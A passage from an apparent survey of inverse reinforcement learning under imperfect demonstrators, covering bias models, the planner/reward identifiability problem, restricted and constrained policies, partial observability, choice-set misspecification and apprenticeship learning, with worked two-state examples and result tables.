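Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to learn the demonstrators' quality from the demonstrations. They assume that each demonstrator i follows a maximum causal entropy policy with precision βᵢ for the true reward plus a personal bias. Their method estimates the shared reward, the biases and the precisions jointly by maximum likelihood. When it updates the shared reward, it gives more weight to demonstrators with higher estimated precision. The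 method requires knowing which demonstrator produced each trajectory, but not how good each demonstrator is.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises their objective but is not the only reward that does. If the biases are unrestricted, every shared reward can fit equally well. The likelihood depends only on βᵢ(R + biasᵢ), so an opposite change in every bias can cancel any change in R. Suppose one demonstrator's choices in X imply a gap of 1 in favour of Left, and another's imply a gap of 0.4 in favour of Right. The true gap could be 1 in favour of Left, with a large bias in the second demonstrator only, or 0.3 in favour of Left, with equal and opposite biases in the two demonstrators. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption, such as that the biases average to zero.

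### When most demonstrators are wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can keep a large error even when the intersection has almost none. Their example for maximum entropy has one state and two actions. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better action 99% of the time, and the observer declares a bound of 0.01 for that demonstrator. Three others always take the worse action, and the observer declares a bound of 1 for them, which excludes nothing. Under the good demonstrator's bound, the worse action can appear better by at most about 0.01. But a maximum entropy method that uses the same noise level for all four adds up their evidence and assigns all the reward to the worse action.

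The proof covers methods that fix each demonstrator's noise level in advance, even those that set it using the declared bounds, because enough bad demonstrators can always outweigh the good one. Estimating the noise levels does not help in this example, because the bad demonstrators are perfectly consistent and so appear precise, and the best fit treats the good demonstrator as noise.

The example for ranking methods is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two almost always take the second action, and one always takes the third. The ranking method is given only the comparisons showing that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the last. It assigns all the reward to the second action, because more of the comparisons favour it. If the data also showed that the first demonstrator is better than the two who prefer the second action, the same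 method would assign all the reward to the best action. The intersection method, meanwhile, is given a bound of 0 for the first demonstrator, which already implies that this demonstrator is optimal.

The intersection method can tolerate a majority of bad demonstrators because a single tight bound is enough to exclude a reward. For the same reason, a single bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. In the two-action example, this happens if the observer declares a bound of 0.01 for one of the bad demonstrators, and adding more good demonstrators cannot undo this.

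## Can the expert's mistakes be modelled or learned?

An observer can account for an expert's mistakes only with information that the expert's behaviour does not contain. Without it, any reward fits any policy, because some pattern of mistakes can always explain the difference between what the expert wants and what it does. Researchers have mainly supplied this information either by writing particular biases into the behavioural model by hand or by learning the model from tasks where they already know the reward.

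### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner. The planner is a behavioural model that contains all the person's rationality and biases, and the observer does not know it. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

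Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

Suppose an expert in the original two-state world always goes Right. One explanation is that it has the rewards in the table but overvalues Right by 2 in every state, out of habit. In X it would value Right at 2 and Left at 1, and in Y it would value Right at 5 and Left at 0. At least four other pairs of a reward and a way of choosing actions produce the same policy. The last column gives the true return, with γ = 0.9, of an agent that plans perfectly with each reward.

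| Planner | Reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalues Right by 2 | 1 for Left in X, 3 for Right in Y | 20 |
| Takes the best action | 1 for Right in both states | 15 |
| Goes Right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything from 0 to 20 |
| Takes the worst action | −1 for Right in both states | 5 |
| Reverses the reward, then overvalues Right by 2 | −1 for Left in X, −3 for Right in Y | 0 |

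Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate and show how to build them for any policy. The bottom row uses another general method, reversing both the planner and the reward. The reversals cancel in every environment, so observing the expert in more environments can never distinguish a pair from its reverse.

The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy, there is a reward under which its suboptimality gap is at least half the largest gap that any policy has under any reward. To see why, suppose the largest gap is M, and policy π′ has this gap under reward R. If we add the gaps of any policy π under R and −R, its returns under the two rewards cancel. The best policy under −R does at least as well under −R as π′ does, so the sum is at least M. One of the two gaps is therefore at least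 M/2, and the expert's behaviour rules out neither reward.

In the two-state world with rewards between −1 and 1, every deterministic policy has a gap of 20 under the reward that gives −1 for the actions it chooses and 1 for the others. Choosing actions at random never has a gap above 10. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore gets the best guarantee by ignoring the expert and acting at random.

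### Does simplicity single out the true pair?

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue as follows:

1. A short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair, by applying the planner to the reward.
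2. Short programs can also build each degenerate pair from the policy, for example by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little extra code, so the true reward and its negative are about equally simple.

These steps require a programming language that can express the operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that count running time. Under these measures, the result still holds for the planner that ignores the reward, and it holds for the other two degenerate pairs if planners have access to the program that computes the reward.

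The argument also depends on the true pair being clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that the true pair must specify every human bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the true pair would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds about their own.

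The conjecture holds for the expert who always goes Right, since "always go Right" is a shorter description than two rewards and a habit. It is less clear for a person who acts in thousands of situations. A list of everything the person does would be very long, and the shortest way to generate it might be to start from the person's real goals and biases. In that case, the degenerate pairs would be slightly more complex than the true pair. This could be so even if the biases are complex, because complex biases make the behaviour complex too.

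Even a slight difference in complexity could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of code. If reversing the planner and the reward takes ten extra bits, the true pair starts out about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann do not say how much extra code is needed. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer of the submitted version asked for an upper limit on it, because the number of pairs that count as simple grows exponentially with that limit. The reviewer first objected that the paper's assumption of a complex true pair was strong and unjustified, but later found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

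If nothing in a person's brain corresponds to a reward function, the simplest account of the person's behaviour might not divide into a planner and a reward. Someone would still have to decide which parts are goals and which are mistakes.

### What extra evidence can rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

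One of their examples shows how evidence about a person's reasoning could help. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. An observer who could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. But the observer would first have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

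The theorem depends on an unrestricted set of planners. It does not apply if the observer assumes a single planner, such as the Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1, but that assumption may be wrong. The observer can instead allow a limited family of biases and use other evidence to identify the right bias.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 overvalues Right by an unknown amount b in both states. It takes Right 60% of the time in X and 98.8% of the time in Y, so its log odds of going Right are 0.4 and 4.4. Each figure is the true advantage of Right in that state plus b, so the observer has two equations in three unknowns. If the observer also knows that the true advantage of Right in Y is 3, it can correctly infer that b is 1.4 and that Left is better by 1 in X.

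This inference fails if the expert has different biases in different tasks. The expert discussed earlier, who had a habit only in X, takes Right 60% of the time in X and 95% of the time in Y. The same calculation gives b = 0, and the observer wrongly concludes that Right is better by 0.4 in X.

Stated preferences can help too. If the expert says it prefers Left in X, an observer who believes this can discard every reward that makes Right at least as good there. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that always lies could produce the same words. Trusting people's statements is therefore a normative assumption, though a common one. It is also only partly true, because *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists anchoring, framing and groupthink among the factors that can distort people's stated preferences.

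### Writing biases in by hand

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, two systematic departures from rationality, to a noisy model of choice.

A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), so its preferences can reverse as time passes. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). A "naive" agent plans as if its preferences will never change, while a "sophisticated" agent predicts the change and plans around it.

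In Evans and colleagues' examples, agents walk through a small town to find lunch. A naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The observer starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and agent types, and uses Bayes' rule to update them jointly.

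In one test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak support for the model's inference, since the margin of error was 7 percentage points and people's guesses about the agent may be wrong. But it shows that many people do not simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

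Their other experiments suggest that people's explanations depend on what they know about the agent. When participants knew the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible reason for stopping at the doughnut shop. Without this background, they more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

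### Why the right bias model may not be enough

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may still be unable to tell what would be best for that person. In its main example, someone can buy a gym membership (−1) or go home (0). After buying it, they can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start, when its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

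It is then unclear what counts as optimal, and Skalse and Abate define three possibilities. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist for every reward in finite problems that always end within a fixed number of steps, so a version of the assumption that an optimal policy exists still holds. But a resolute agent may have to act differently in the same state at different times, which a memoryless policy cannot do.

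Now suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and that k = 1. Both of these rewards produce the same behaviour:

| What the person wants | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| To sign up for things | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the person assigns a value of 1 to buying, −1 to exercising and 0 to going home, so a noisy version of the naive model also gives the same action probabilities for both rewards. But an adviser who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would recommend exercising under the first reward, where the full plan is worth 8.9, and going home after buying under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every reward in nearly all environments that always end, unless the person gives next-step rewards the same weight γ as the adviser.

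### What a wrong bias model can do

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the observer's model leaves out the bias that matters. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last possible day. After six days, a model that allows only random errors assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does it, the model treats all her choices as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

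Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

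Checking predictions may not reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal but small errors about the plan could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100.

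### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the expert's planner so that they wouldn't have to choose a bias. Their neural network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, through steps that resemble repeated use of the Bellman equation. After training the network to imitate the expert's planning, they could infer a reward by adjusting the network's reward input until its policy matched the expert's.

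To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments. They tested two versions of this approach, each with a further assumption. The first assumed that some rewards were known. It trained a planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards but assumed that the expert was close to optimal. It started with a planner trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

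The twelve simulated experts were of six types (optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without random noise. They moved through 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had nonzero rewards. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that planning with the inferred reward earned, averaged over all the experts.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
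| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational expert | 79.7 |
| Assume an optimal expert | 67.0 |
| Learn both together, without that starting point | 2.6 |

The method in the bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The rewards it inferred were almost useless, even though it was the best at predicting what experts would do after the walls moved. For the optimal expert, for example, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

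Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the expert's biases. For the optimal expert, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while learning from known rewards scored 86.9%. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because exact planning was better only when its assumption about noise was roughly right. Across the six experts without noise, the exact planner averaged 95.8% and learning from known rewards averaged 86.6%. Across the six noisy experts, the exact planner averaged 48.1% and learning from known rewards averaged 92.5%.

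### Newer approaches

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training examples come from tasks with known rewards. The method also works for behaviour that isn't an attempt to earn the reward, such as a gesture towards a goal. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations about as well as those demonstrations allowed.

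The condition on new behaviour is demanding because the new expert must make the same mistakes as the experts in the training data. Suppose every expert in the training data overvalues Right by 1.4. The network learns that taking Right 60% of the time in X means that Left is better by 1. If a new expert without this bias behaves the same way, Right is better by 0.4, but the network still infers that Left is better. Researchers can obtain known rewards by giving people goals to pursue, but they must then assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing goals of their own.

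Other recent methods collect or weigh evidence differently. People who demonstrate a task to a robot may neglect something they care about because they aren't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the person is told what to attend to and then gives more demonstrations. The robot fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations, with a separate level of rationality for each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with people's judgements of AI systems' answers. It criticises methods that give less weight to every judgement made in a situation prone to bias, because some people avoid the bias. Its own method adjusts the assumed rationality for each judgement.

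Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an expert that is still learning. They assume either that its average loss compared with good behaviour shrinks to zero or that its policy converges to a Boltzmann-rational one, without specifying its early mistakes. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that none is possible in other cases. If an expert starts with a habit of going Right in X but gradually loses it, its later choices show that Left is better, but an observer who weights all its choices equally may conclude that Right is.

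## What if the expert could choose only among some policies?

Behaviour that looks like a mistake may be the best the expert could do. The expert may lack information, memory or physical ability, or may not have noticed an option that the observer can see. If the observer compares the expert's policy with policies the expert could never have followed, standard IRL can rule out the true reward even though the expert made no error.

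### Fewer alternatives, fewer inequalities

A reward belongs to the ordinary feasible set if the expert's expected return under it is at least as high as that of every other policy. If the expert can use only the policies in some set Π, it makes the best of its options when its expected return is at least as high as that of every policy in Π. Any reward that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the feasible set relative to Π contains the ordinary one. If the expert makes the best of its options, the true reward always belongs to the feasible set relative to Π, but it may not belong to the ordinary one.

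Suppose an expert in the original two-state world has the rewards in the table but cannot tell X from Y. It has to go Right with the same probability p in both states, which earns

½(1 − p) × 1 + ½p × 3 = 0.5 + p

per step. Its best policy is therefore to always go Right, for 1.5 per step, against 0.5 for always going Left. An observer who thinks the expert could have used any policy wrongly concludes that Right is at least as good as Left in X.

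Again let u be how much better Left is than Right in X, and w how much better Right is than Left in Y. The ordinary inequalities are u ≤ 0 and w ≥ 0. For the expert who cannot tell the states apart, the only inequality is w ≥ u, which comes from comparing "always Right" with "always Left" summed over both states. The true values, u = 1 and w = 3, satisfy it. If all four rewards can range over the same interval, the ordinary set contains a quarter of all reward functions and the restricted set contains half. The restricted set correctly leaves open which action is better in X, because this expert never made a separate choice there.

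Other limits remove other inequalities. An expert that physically cannot go Left in X also always goes Right, but its behaviour implies only that w ≥ 0.

### Limits on totals

Some limits apply to totals, such as a fuel budget or a cap on the expected time in a dangerous area. An MDP with limits of this kind is called a constrained MDP. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its feasible reward set exactly. For an expert who acts without noise, every feasible reward is a sum of three parts:

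- a potential-shaping term
- a non-negative multiple of the cost behind each limit that the expert has used up completely
- a penalty of any size for each state-action pair that the expert never uses

Standard IRL ignores how constraints affect the expert's choices. Suppose the expert in the original two-state world can see the state but may go Right on at most 25% of steps. Its best policy is to go Left in X and mix both actions evenly in Y, which earns 1.25 per step. Under standard IRL, this mixture implies that the two actions are equally good in Y. Under the constrained version, it implies only that w ≥ 0 and u ≥ −w, meaning that Right is worth using and that Y is the better place to use it.

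Standard IRL can still find a reward that fits, because a penalty for using Right can stand in for the limit. If the reward subtracted 3 for each use of Right, the expert would gain nothing from it in Y and would have no reason to exceed its allowance. But this reward misleads a learner without the limit, which would also gain nothing by going Right in Y.

The problem remains when the expert is noisy. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, a maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 2, so it would normally take the better one 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps this at 75%. An observer who ignores the rule can infer only a reward gap of log 3, about 1.1, while one who knows the rule accepts any gap of at least that size, including the true one.

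Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, for MCE experts, the observer must know the reward up to an added constant to guarantee that the inferred reward produces the right behaviour after any small change in the transition probabilities and under any level of the limits. The observer never knows that much when there are two or more states and the reward is unrestricted. It can know the reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of those features has the form of potential shaping plus the costs of the limits.

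### No policy is best from every state

An expert who lacks an action in some states still has an optimal policy, because an MDP with fewer actions is still an MDP. Limits that tie different states together can destroy the existence assumption. Take the expert who cannot tell X from Y, and let γ be 0.4:

| Policy | Return from X | Return from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Always Right | 1.00 | 4.00 |

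Going Right more often lowers the return from X and raises the return from Y, so no policy available to this expert, including one that mixes the actions, is best from both states. The same is true for any γ below 0.5. With γ = 0.9, "always Right" is best from both. But if the reward for Right in Y were 1.1 instead of 3, "always Left" would again be better from X (5.5 against 4.95) and "always Right" from Y (6.05 against 4.5). For every γ below 1, there is some reward for which no available policy is best from both states.

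*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) gave an early proof that such cases exist. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) makes a general argument. Comparing policies by their value in every state gives only a partial order, since one policy may be better in some states and worse in others. When every policy is available, at least one is as good as or better than all the others in every state. A restricted set usually has no such policy, and then "the best available policy" has no meaning.

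Giving each state a weight and ranking policies by their weighted average value fixes this. Any two policies can then be compared, and a best one exists if the set of available policies is closed. For example, the set is not closed if the expert must keep some chance of going Left, however small, and there is still no best policy. The expected return J is a weighted average of this kind, with weights given by the start distribution, and the comparison of 1.5 with 0.5 per step relied on it.

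Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the start of a long life, since the agent may never return to its starting states. For example, if the expert with γ = 0.4 always starts in X, it does best to always go Left. It gains 1 immediately but then averages 0.5 per step forever, when it could average 1.5. Like Singh and colleagues, they prefer to weight each state by how often the policy visits it, which is equivalent to maximising the average reward per step, whatever the value of γ.

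In IRL, however, the observer needs to know the criterion that the expert used. An observer who knows that this expert always starts in X correctly infers that w ≤ 4u, but would wrongly infer that w ≤ u by assuming that the expert starts in a random state or maximises average reward. The start distribution makes no difference to an unrestricted expert who is optimal in every state, but it becomes part of the behavioural model when the expert is restricted.

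### Randomness, memory and the difficulty of finding the best policy

A restriction can also make randomness useful. Take the world where Left leads to X and Right leads to Y, and suppose that each move between the states pays 1 and staying costs 1. This is a version of an example from Singh and colleagues. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Expert | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Cannot see the state, but alternates between Left and Right | At least 8 |
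| Cannot see the state and chooses at random | 0 |
| Cannot see the state and always takes the same action | At most −8 |

If the start is equally likely to be X or Y, choosing at random is the only optimal policy for an expert with neither sight nor memory. In an unrestricted MDP, no reward makes a stochastic policy the only optimal one, so the restriction changes which policies a reward can produce. An observer who ignores the restriction sees a 50:50 mixture in both states and concludes that the expert has no preferences. Comparing the expert only with deterministic policies is also no longer enough, because the best alternative may be stochastic.

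Finding the best policy in a restricted set can be very hard. This is a problem for the many IRL algorithms that have to predict the expert's policy for each reward they try. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that has several base policies and picks one at random at each step, with fixed probabilities. They prove that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, even approximately, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The unrestricted problem is much easier. They also give an efficient approximate method for base policies whose occupancy measures overlap heavily.

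The expert may not find its best policy either. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) describes an agent that cannot tell a left state from a right one. The penalty is 2 for changing state, 1 per step for staying on the left and 0 for staying on the right. With γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, the expected total penalty is 5.4 for always going left and 1.2 for always going right. But an agent that always goes left and tries going right once will usually go straight back, incurring the penalty for changing state twice. An expert who learns by small adjustments can therefore get stuck going left. Its policy is then not the best one available to it, so even the restricted inequalities would exclude its true reward.

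### Wrong assumptions about the expert's options

The observer may not know which options the expert had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

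Suppose the expert chooses exactly the best of its options. Leaving out an option that the expert had removes a true inequality, which loses information but cannot exclude the true reward. Adding an option that the expert lacked does harm if that option is better than what the expert chose, as the cheaper peanuts were. If the option is worse, the extra inequality is also true and does no harm.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with a noisy choice model. A simulated person chose the best path from a limited set through a 20 × 20 grid containing lava. The robot was given the value of reaching the goal but had to infer the values of touching lava and of each extra time step. The table shows how much return the robot lost on average by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, with 24 cases per row. A negative loss means the robot did better with the wrong set.

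| Robot's assumed set | Did the person have the best path? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some paths missing, others wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some paths missing, others wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most errors did not matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. The loss is greatest when the person's choice is the worst path in the robot's assumed set. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could also have taken several shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

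The expert who cannot tell X from Y shows how this happens. Suppose the observer thinks this expert chose "always Right" over "Left in X, Right in Y", and considers no other options. The observer then concludes only that Right is better in X, which is false. If it had considered all four deterministic policies, it would at least also have learned that Right is better in Y.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from the real set as from the assumed one, and if every pair of sets is as likely to occur in one order as in the other. Swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the losses and gains cancel. This explains the symmetry of the first two rows. But the second condition is doubtful in practice, because an observer is probably more likely to overlook an expert's limits than to invent them.

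They advise erring towards assuming a large set. The evidence that this helps is weak, since the average gain was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49. A larger set is also more likely to include a better option that the expert never had. In another of their tests, the expert considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. That extra path led to a loss of 0.67. It seems safer to add only options that the expert almost certainly considered.

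### Experts who see only part of the state

An expert with imperfect senses but a good memory can combine everything it has seen into a belief, which gives the probability of each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends Ng and Russell's inequalities to such experts. If we treat the belief as the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states, and an optimal policy exists again.

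Suppose the expert in the original two-state world has a sensor that identifies the state correctly 80% of the time. When the sensor indicates X, Left is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and Right is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the expert goes Left. When it indicates Y, the expert goes Right. An observer who sees only the true states sees the expert take the better action 80% of the time in both states. A Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 then gives a gap of 1.4 in each state, although the true gaps are 1 and 3.

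An observer who knows about the sensor gets the inequalities 0.8u ≥ 0.2w and 0.8w ≥ 0.2u, and correctly concludes that w must lie between u/4 and 4u. The behaviour of a perfectly informed optimal expert would reveal less, implying only that u and w are not negative. The uncertain expert has to weigh a possible loss in X against a possible loss in Y, so its choices provide evidence about the relative size of those losses.

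In larger problems the inequalities become unmanageable, because there are infinitely many beliefs and infinitely many policies to compare. Choi and Kim describe the expert's policy as a small machine, in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. They check only policies that deviate from it by one step, at beliefs the expert reaches. For a machine with two nodes, two actions and two observations, there are 16 such policies, and two more refined methods reduce this to 8 and 4. The resulting conditions never exclude the true reward of an optimal expert, but they may admit rewards under which the expert is not optimal.

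### Experts who saw more than the observer

The observer may instead have less information than the expert. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) calls this typical when a learner sees only part of a demonstration. If the records of the two-state world list actions but not states, an expert who always follows "Left in X, Right in Y" appears to choose at random.

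*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. It is equally possible that every decision was right and the reason is missing from the data.

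Their method measures how much information would have to be missing for the experts to be nearly optimal. It first fits one reward to all the trajectories, using only the recorded observations. It then keeps that reward fixed and gives each trajectory its own adjustments to the rewards for actions in different regions of the state space. A penalty keeps these adjustments small and few, and their average total size measures the missing information. The table shows how often the model predicted the expert's action before and after the adjustments. For the navigation tasks, the table counts only the regions where hidden information affected the choice.

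| Data | Before | After | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, one variable hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, only time visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
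| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the simulated tasks, where the researchers knew what information they had hidden, the adjustments were larger when more was missing. When a single fact was hidden, the adjustment was about the same whether that fact affected one decision or two. In the intensive care data, which record real treatments for low blood pressure, adding variables that predict little left the size of the adjustment almost unchanged, at 13.56.

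The method assumes that the experts are nearly optimal, so it cannot test whether they are. If one doctor prefers a drug out of habit and another does not, the adjustments will fit the difference as if it came from an unrecorded fact about the patients. The intensive care model also had 120 adjustable numbers for each patient's stay, one for each combination of 30 regions and four treatments. Because the model was so flexible, the rise in accuracy to about 90% is weak evidence that the doctors had good reasons. Benac and colleagues present the measure as a guide to how far to trust a data set and do not try to recover the missing facts.

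## What if the learner cannot reproduce the expert's policy?

If a learner can reproduce the expert's policy, it can perform as well as the expert without learning the true reward. Otherwise, it has to make some mistakes, and it needs some information about the reward to choose the ones that lose the least reward.

### Imitation as a game

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used IRL to find a good policy rather than the correct reward, an approach they called apprenticeship learning. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights of limited size. Two policies with nearly the same average feature totals then have nearly the same return, whatever the weights. Their algorithm finds the weights for which the expert's return most exceeds that of the learner's best policy so far, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the learner's set. It repeats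 this until the difference is small for all allowed weights.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire recast the problem in 2007 as a game between two players. The learner picks a policy π from the set Π that it can represent. An adversary picks the reward r, from some class ℛ, that most favours the expert. The learner's aim is

min over π in Π of max over r in ℛ of [J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)],

where π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, r) is the expected return of π under r. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, use the same game and point out that it has an equilibrium if both sets are compact and convex. Practical algorithms alternate between training a classifier to supply the reward, as in adversarial IRL, and improving the learner's policy for that reward.

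Suppose the learner finds a policy for which the adversary's best lead is ε. If the true reward is in ℛ, the adversary could have chosen it, so the learner's true return is within ε of the expert's. This holds even if the expert is not optimal and the learner does not know the true reward. If Π contains the expert's policy (expert realisability), the learner can reduce the lead to zero by copying the expert. Every reward then gives a lead of zero, so the adversary's final reward may be far from the true one.

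The learner can even beat the expert if the reward class is narrow enough. Syed and Schapire assumed that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so more of any feature is never bad. Suppose an expert in the original two-state world chooses the better action 90% of the time, and the two features are "Left in X" and "Right in Y". Each feature occurs on 45% of the expert's steps, so whatever the weights, the expert earns 0.45 per step, while the policy "Left in X, Right in Y" earns 0.5. If the adversary could also reward the expert's mistakes, the learner would have to copy them to be sure of doing as well as the expert.

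### Choosing among mistakes

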